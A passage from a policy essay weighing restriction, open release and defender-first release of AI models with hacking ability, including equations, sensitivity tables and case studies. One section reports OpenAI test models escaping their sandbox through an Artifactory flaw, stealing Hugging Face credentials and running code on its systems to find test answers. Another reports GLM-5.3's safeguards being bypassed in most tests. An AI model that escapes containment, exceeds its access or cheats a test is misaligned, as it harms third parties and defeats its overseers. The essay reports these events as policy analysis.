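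| Build models that nobody can fine-tune for new dangerous uses | Fine-tuning | Low |

"High" means that there is no technological hurdle, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. The only two measures in the table that would still work after the weights got out are both graded low, which strengthens the argument for acting before release. But the grades leave out politics. A limit on open release is technically easy only because it is a rule, and governments would have to agree on it and enforce it.

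Barnett and colleagues would rather stop dangerous models from being trained, so most of their list concerns chips and data centres. They concede that this would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous systems after people have built them would take even more intrusive measures.

### Rival states and criminals

Restriction can aim to keep capabilities from rival governments or to keep them from criminals and terrorists. Amodei separates these aims in the Anthropic statement. The first worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and the second is that somebody will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Open release is irrelevant to the first worry because, as Amodei notes, the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army.

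| Pathway | Rival state | Criminals or terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Useful, but a state with its own AI industry can do without it | Their main pathway |
| Leak or theft | Within reach of a good intelligence agency | Difficult at a well-guarded company |
| Distillation | Partly makes up for a shortage of chips | Too expensive on a large scale, but they benefit if the distiller publishes its model |
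| Independent development | The main pathway, if it can get chips | Out of reach for the most advanced models |
| Fine-tuning | Easy | Fairly easy once somebody has released a suitable model |

Anthropic accordingly wants chip export controls and action against large-scale distillation for the first aim, and compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models for the second. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the two groups differently. They would deny capabilities to terrorists, but they consider it implausible that a company could secure its weights against a superpower, so they would deter rival states by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looked likely to upset the balance of power.

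Several common objections apply to only one of the two aims. A Lawfare commentary calls it a fallacy to think the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals. A Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push other countries towards Chinese models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) thinks that restricting access won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. All three may be right without affecting the argument about unskilled criminals. It is also a mistake to use a tool meant for foreign rivals against crime. Another Just Security article observes that export controls on open models do little about misuse at home.

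The aims overlap because a Chinese company that cannot get chips or distil American models has less to publish, so criminals have less to download. But the aims can also conflict. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, which requires China's agreement, yet he also wants to deny China chips. MacCarthy believes the American and Chinese governments could still cooperate on narrow technical risks that threaten both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates a plan to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls.

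### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were bitter rivals, so there is a precedent for rivals working together to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. It is less clear whether the rest of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds.

Nuclear nonproliferation depends heavily on controlling materials. The basic physics of a bomb is public, but building one also takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large industrial plants can produce. Inspectors can weigh the stock to check whether any is missing. An AI model's weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and no inspector can confirm that every copy is gone. Nuclear nonproliferation offers almost no guidance on recovering weights once they are public.

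Supporters of the comparison reply that chips are the scarce material. Training an advanced model takes thousands of them, and Barnett and colleagues note that chip production depends on dozens of highly advanced factories, which are expensive, large and fragile. This is a good reply for unpublished capabilities, but once a model's weights are public, a shortage of chips only limits how many people can run it and how many copies they can run.

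The cost of training to a given level of capability also halves every six months, on the estimate Kembery cites, while the amount of uranium in a bomb does not. If the whole fall came from needing less computation, an actor with a tenth of the necessary computing power would have enough after about 20 months (3.3 halvings), and one with a hundredth would have enough after about 40. Chip controls can therefore delay access to a capability, but a fixed limit will not prevent it permanently.

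The comparison works better for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. A would-be bioterrorist needs laboratory skills and materials as well as instructions, and governments can restrict some of those materials. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could show people how to use widely available materials instead. A hacker needs only the model, a computer to run it on and a network connection.

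### What the case has to show

To justify restricting a particular release, supporters must show that the model would add to what attackers can already do. They must also show that the restriction would delay the attackers they have in mind, even after those attackers turn to other pathways, and that it would bind foreign developers, since a single release abroad could undo it. The delay has to be worth more than what defenders and ordinary users lose by waiting. For rival states, controls on chips and distillation would instead have to slow a government that can train its own models, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

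## The case for open release

Supporters of open release mostly accept that some people will misuse open-weight models. They doubt that withholding a model prevents much of that misuse, because attackers have other tools, and they think withholding it does considerable harm to defenders and ordinary users.

### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its method for assessing open models on marginal risk, which it defines as the extent to which an open model increases deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

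To estimate the marginal risk of some kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. find out how much of this harm occurs without open models;
3. find out what defences already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences;
5. ask how easily defenders could respond to the added harm, perhaps with open models of their own;
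6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. They say those six are insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but they don't call them wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves, which show that the method doesn't always favour release. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used free tools for this for years, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise can then run it on a laptop.

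The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers. Models have since become much better at hacking, and the assumption about access proved wrong in at least one case, in July 2026, which is described below. The method still works, but the rating needs to be redone.

The method caught on quickly. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. OpenAI applied the idea before it released its gpt-oss models that August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with closed models and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI fine-tuned its own models for harmful tasks but did not fine-tune the Chinese ones. An attacker could do so,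 which means the comparison probably exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added.

A weakness of the method is that the baseline shifts with each release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 10%, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total ends up 2.6 times as high as it began. The warning is notable because Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method can't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or count risks that nobody has thought of.

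### Whom a restriction delays

Marginal risk compares a model with other tools, but later arguments for release compare how restriction affects different people. An intelligence agency that can't download a model may steal it or build its own, whereas a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably can't do either. Restriction may therefore delay the volunteer more than the agency.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies this argument to countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. Most governments cannot train an advanced model, but they can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. If a restriction takes that option away and no supervised alternative replaces it, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation.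 A restriction meant to reduce risk could therefore mainly reduce oversight.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools, and a ring that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither involves a restriction on open weights or shows how much activity moved elsewhere rather than stopping. A model on a private server is also hard to oversee, even if its owner downloaded it legally. Gomes recognises this and wants to combine openness with controls built into AI chips, which could log large training runs and stop unauthorised copies of the most capable models from running. Older chips without these controls would stay in use for years, so for now a developer has to choose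 between restricting a model and releasing it without the protection that Gomes's argument relies on.

The technology industry made a broader case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. The copy Nvidia published has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. Much of the letter concerns competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

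Advocates of open release concede that a developer loses control of weights after release, but they compare open models to open-source software, where many people inspect the code and fix its flaws. The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because software users have a reason to install a fixed version, while an attacker has good reason to keep the old model when the developer publishes a safer one.

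The letter contains no measurements, and many of its signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although they offer mostly closed models, so commercial interest explains their signatures less easily. Commey points out that private incentives can distort the release decision in either direction. A company that sells hosted access may restrict its model more than is good for society, while one that wants its model to become a standard may release too much because the harm from misuse falls on others.

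### The Hugging Face break-in

Supporters of release got their best example from Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, eight days before the letter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing.

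The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find software flaws and exploit them. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking so that it could measure their full ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a program called Artifactory.

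According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents running on these models began exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory on July 8 and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. Over the next three days the agents used stolen credentials and malicious datasets to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19.

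Hugging Face had caught the intrusion earlier, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its staff then had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

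Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks concluded that the safeguards had harmed defence. Willison thought the incident helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting security. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, was more restrained, saying the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines.

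This case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate defensive work during a live incident, and that an open-weight model can be an adequate substitute. How often this happens is unknown. Commey notes that nobody has run a matched comparison of the models, and that Hugging Face did not name the providers or report how long an exception would have taken. The refusals affected the investigation but not the original detection. The attack came from closed models with reduced safeguards, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented it, and there is no evidence that releasing more open-weight models would have either.

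GLM-5.2 was useful because it would handle attack material. The same trait worried SaferAI, and attackers can download the model as easily as Hugging Face did. The marginal test applies to benefits as well as risks. Since GLM-5.2 was already public, the benefit of publishing a stronger model would be only what it lets defenders do beyond what GLM-5.2 already allows.

Defenders could also get such help without a public release. Commey suggests giving incident responders a private copy of a model in advance, or offering an emergency mode on hosted services to responders who have proved their identity. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident. These arrangements suit a well-known company better than thousands of small software projects that no provider has heard of.

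### Delay in equations

Commey's model formalizes the argument about delay using the acquisition rates introduced earlier: λS for sophisticated attackers, who can pursue substitutes even under restriction, and λD for the many scattered defenders.

The model first asks how much time each group spends with the capability if the developer withholds it. Time counts for less the later it comes, at a discount rate ρ. An actor who gets a substitute at time *T* and keeps it has e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ of discounted access. Averaging over the possible values of *T* gives

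*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Discounted access time rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more of it than defenders exactly when λS exceeds λD. With Commey's illustrative values (λS = 0.95, λD = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35 a year), attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. An immediate release would give both groups 1/ρ, or 2.86. Restriction therefore reduces attackers' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' by 0.95. Whether delaying attackers justifies the longer delay to defenders depends on how much harm attackers do and how much good defenders do.

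A government may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. By time *t*, group *i* has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*). Release raises that probability to 1. If the capability is worth *q*ᵢ to the group, release adds

*q*ᵢ × e^(−λᵢ*t*)

When a capability is equally useful to attackers and defenders, releasing it gives a larger gain to the group that is slower to find substitutes. This supports release when defenders are slower, but Commey gives two counterexamples in which attackers gain more. The table lists them below the illustrative baseline, with gains measured after one year.

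| Case | λS | λD | *q*S | *q*D | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative baseline | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.472 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Attackers get more use from the capability | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the middle row, attackers would wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders only eight months, so release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. In the bottom row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to attackers because the capability is worth five times as much to them. This last result depends on the date chosen. After about 13 months, release adds more to defenders, because attackers would probably have had a substitute by then anyway.

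Commey then asks when release is better for society overall. In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of release over control is

Ψ(λS) = Ψ(0) + (α*q*S/ρ) × λS/(λS + ρ)

where α is the harm done per unit of attacker capability. The attackers' rate matters only under control, since release gives them the model at once. The faster they find substitutes, the less harm control prevents, and the better release looks by comparison.

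But the last fraction can never exceed 1, so fast attackers can improve the case for release by at most α*q*S/ρ. Suppose that release would be worse than control if attackers had no substitutes at all, and let θ be the size of that disadvantage as a share of this maximum. Release then becomes the better policy once λS passes

λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 50%, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. That average would have to be less than 8.6 months at θ = 80%, and less than two months at 95%. Severe misuse by other people, or large irreversible losses, could push θ to 100% or above, where there is no threshold and control is better however quickly attackers find substitutes. There is also no threshold if release is better from the start, for example because it brings large benefits for privacy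 and innovation.

### Attackers with few substitutes

The model also supports the main argument against release. Some attackers are opportunistic and act mainly because a public AI model makes it easy. If their acquisition rate λO is close to zero, then e^(−λO*t*) is close to 1 and release gives them nearly the whole value of the capability. The criminal in the earlier example had a rate of 0.05 a year without open releases. After a year, release would add 95% of the capability's full value for that criminal, compared with 39% for a sophisticated attacker at Commey's baseline rate.

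This can easily outweigh the gain to defenders. In the baseline row of the table, defenders gain about 0.05 more than sophisticated attackers. Suppose that a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in sophisticated attackers' hands, and that its full value to opportunists is 1. Then release does net harm if a unit in opportunists' hands does more than about 5% as much harm. Irreversible losses would lower that limit. Benefits outside security would raise it, as would the extra protection that comes from having many defenders at work on different systems. (The baseline figures are invented, so the 5% only shows how sensitive the result is.)

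Supporters of release can answer that the largest open-weight models are too hard for opportunists to use. Tse and colleagues agree that serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. However, they point out that ordinary users can download a copy whose safeguards a professional team has already removed.

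A better answer is that opportunists may get the capability from another developer's release. If rival developers' open releases bring the criminal's total rate of acquiring the capability to 1.55 a year, then after a year one more release adds only 21% of the full value. The first developer to publish a dangerous capability therefore gives opportunists far more than one that publishes when comparable models are already out or about to appear. But every developer can justify its own release by citing those it expects from others, and if they all do, the capability becomes public sooner than any of them predicted.

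## The case for using the delay to prepare

A third group of writers thinks people can slow the spread of a dangerous capability but not stop it. On this view, a delay helps only if somebody uses it to build defences. These writers accept some restriction at first but expect widely available models to catch up eventually.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) responds to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues for keeping dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. Toner agrees that terrorists would try to use such models and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she doubts that a permanent ban could work.

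A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, or a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice engineer smallpox. Frontier models stay expensive to train, but the cost of reaching a fixed capability keeps falling. Toner estimates that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had shrunk in the same way, inspectors would have started by monitoring a few enrichment plants and ended up monitoring everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

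Toner proposes to treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Limited restrictions, such as keeping new models closed for some months or years, lengthen the buffer by delaying its end. Better forecasting lengthens it by starting it earlier, because defenders can begin work once they clearly see a capability coming. In 2025, Toner thought the world had already entered the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens.

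Many of the defences don't involve AI. For biology, Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. For cyberattacks, it includes training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner, who claims no expertise in either field, offers the list as a sketch.

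New capabilities are harder to forecast than the argument might suggest. GLM-5.3, the successor to the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Both models share a base model, and all the gains came from later training. Z.ai, the developer, admits in its release description that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". If a developer can't foresee what its own next model will do, outsiders may get little warning.

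Toner also concedes that very fast AI progress could defeat the strategy, particularly if several new threats arrived within a few years. The argument covers only misuse by people and does not address how to handle AI systems that escape human control. It allows export controls on chips if their purpose is to limit who can train the most advanced models. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, so their disagreement with Toner is mostly about emphasis.

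### Reducing the harm from a given spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It recommends adaptation as a complement to restriction, which gets harder as more developers build advanced models.

Their definition separates the number of people who have a capability from the harm each of them can do. A rough way to write this is

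harm = attackers with the capability × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

Restriction lowers the first term. Police work can lower the second, patching software can lower the third, and backups or vaccines can lower the fourth. Halving each of the last three would cut the harm by seven eighths, as much as keeping the capability from seven out of eight attackers. This reduction is less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, because one success could do so much damage that an eighth of it would still be a catastrophe.

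Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on well-behaved models or on nonproliferation. They also hold that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Slow organisations may delay some of the harm, but the hospitals and water companies that have to adapt are also slow.

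People may invest too little in resilience because whoever invests bears the cost while the benefits go to everyone, as Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has now committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

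In a defender-first release, a developer gives a capability to selected defenders before it reaches attackers. Software security has long had a similar convention. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update.

The largest trial so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. About 50 organisations received access through Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to mythos.one. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries,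 including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

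Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model rated 6,202 flaws in these projects as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were that severe. Maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to report more slowly. Fixes come faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker public Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws.

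The exclusive period was short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, had already made a similarly large jump in hacking ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

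Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos "have now arrived". The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and the model may not equal Mythos. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before the Mythos announcement. An attacker could still use a weaker model if it were good enough for the attack.

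Z.ai also gave defenders early access, letting selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks before it released the weights (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). It criticised the Mythos arrangement, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools as well (Baptista and Chen). Anthropic partly agrees. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, but its programme had about 200 members after expanding.

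### The odds that a head start works

Commey derives the chance that a defender-first release protects anyone. Let μ be the rate at which the selected defenders finish putting protection in place, so they take 1/μ years on average. Let λS be the attackers' acquisition rate, as before, and let τ be the number of years until public release. The head start works if the defenders finish before the attackers get a substitute and before public release.

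The chance that the defenders finish in a tiny interval d*t* at time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*)d*t*. The chance that the attackers still have nothing at that moment is e^(−λS*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λS)*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λS) is the defenders' chance of finishing first with no deadline. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window. If both sides take six months on average (μ = λS = 2 per year) and the window is half a year, the probability that the head start works is 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.43.

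| Case | μ | λS | τ (years) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Window twice as long | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Attackers half as fast | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Defenders twice as fast | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Two-week window | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps much more than doubling the window, because somebody has usually finished within half a year. With a very short window, the chance is roughly μτ, so extra time helps as much as extra speed. The last row is Commey's own example of a window that seems long but does little for defenders. Even an endless window would raise the chance only to one in nine. Commey therefore wants developers to tie the end of a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date.

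Commey's formula describes one representative deployment, but real defence involves many. Suppose ten defenders work independently at the starting rate, against attackers who all get the capability at once. On average 43% of them finish in time, but the chance that all ten do is about 0.4%. So a head start can protect many organisations and still leave an attacker plenty of targets. The formula also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders.

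For biology the odds look worse, because the defences take longer. If they need three years on average and attackers need six months, the defenders finish first only 14% of the time, however long the developer waits before release. Forecasting can help a good deal here, since nobody needs the new model in order to stockpile masks. With a year's warning before the capability exists, the same defenders would succeed 39% of the time. (Both figures use Commey's assumption of constant rates, which suits a three-year building programme poorly.)

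### Comparing four policies

Commey also compares defender-first release with three alternatives: controlled access, immediate release of open weights with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. The defender-first policy ends with a safeguarded public release. Commey scores each policy's social welfare as its benefits minus the harm from attackers and any permanent losses, with later years counting for less.

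With Commey's illustrative baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly higher than immediate safeguarded release and much higher than the other two policies. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the baseline by repeating the calculation for 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, including the attackers' speed, the amount of casual misuse and the value of having many defenders. A second run used wider ranges for the same inputs.

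| Policy | Best in, main ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges chosen by judgement, so each percentage is the share of those combinations in which a policy wins. The 43.6% in the first row would be the probability that safeguarded release is the best policy only if the true values were equally likely to lie anywhere in those ranges, and nobody has evidence for that. The last column shows how much the choice of ranges matters. Wider ranges nearly double the share for controlled access, while a set of narrower ranges cuts it to 7.7%. The percentages also count a narrow win the same as a large one, and 118 of the 642 wins for defender-first release are close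 to ties.

The conditions that favor each policy are more informative. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The share in which safeguarded open weights are best rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the benefit of having many defenders increases. These results match the earlier arguments for restriction and for release.

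One baseline assumption looks optimistic. Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse, although skilled attackers can remove them. Tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that people with little skill could also get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. A bypass rate doesn't measure deterrence, because some people will give up at the first refusal. But weak safeguards would make both policies that end in safeguarded release look worse.

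### Slow patching

A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto people's computers, and only the last step protects anyone. AI has sped up the first step far more than the others. The security company VulnCheck tracks the public ledger where Anthropic records its findings and what became of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by early September Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, of which the ledger marked 202 as fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

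These numbers make the failure look worse than it is. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and the 217 fixes are 3% of those. The company said in May that its count of fixes was probably too low, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the ledger's total, so the ledger also seems to leave out most of what partners fixed in their own products. Some findings don't need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Even so, 15 recorded fixes in two months is very few when comparable open-weight models are already out.

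The shortage is mostly of people. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The foundation that coordinates much of this work paused its security operations from September 17 to October 6 so that the volunteers could rest. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted findings of security flaws and passes them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

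Publishing a fix can help attackers work out the flaw from the change to the code. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this for Epoch AI with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Mozilla publishes its Firefox fixes before it ships them to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work and only the information that was public when each version came out. It produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. A victim had only to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer.

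The price excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, which an amateur could not easily pay, though later attackers could reuse much of such work. Similar spending on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether open-weight models give attackers an overall advantage. They advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Both browsers now update weekly, but the quickest attack took 12 hours.

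Keeping a fix private may not be enough. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build working attacks from public clues about a flaw. Open-source projects then gain less from keeping a flaw secret until they have a fix, and they need to patch and release faster, which puts more strain on the same volunteers. Gascón describes a week in October when many people were patching everything at once, partly because of php2shell, a flaw in the web programming language PHP that could let attackers run their own code remotely. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, argues that fixing the recent PHP flaws is only the beginning and that open-source security needs sustained investment.

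Stronger models also keep finding flaws in software that defenders have already checked. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*). OpenAI sent Mozilla the flaws and suggested fixes, which should save Mozilla's engineers some time. But attackers will eventually have a similar model, so defenders need a new head start with each generation of models.

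## How fast past capabilities have spread

Once attackers get an adequate substitute for a closed model, defenders lose their head start, and keeping the model closed no longer provides most of its protection. The time it takes attackers to get a substitute has changed a lot since 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3.

### Matching GPT-3

In case studies of nine language models for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Ben Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, 7 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. DeepMind did not publish a paper on Gopher until December 2021, so for a year most outsiders could not have known that anybody had overtaken OpenAI. The first model with open weights that was as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta gave the full-size version only to researchers who applied for it, so other people waited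 longer.

A rich company thus needed less than a third of the time everybody else did. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) identifies access to enough computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Until OPT-175B, developers built their own models like GPT-3, with small changes to known methods, and none released them. The 23 months therefore reflect decisions about publication as well as technical difficulty.

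### Falling costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how computing power becomes less of an obstacle. Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, and better chips reduce the price of computation. As a result, more actors can afford a given level of ability (the "access effect"), and each actor can get more ability for the same money (the "performance effect"). The richest developers therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while other actors gain the older ones.

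A rough calculation shows how the two effects together can produce a steady lag. Suppose a follower spends a fraction *r* of what the leader spends, and that the useful computation each can buy grows by a factor *G* every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

log(1/*r*) / log *G*

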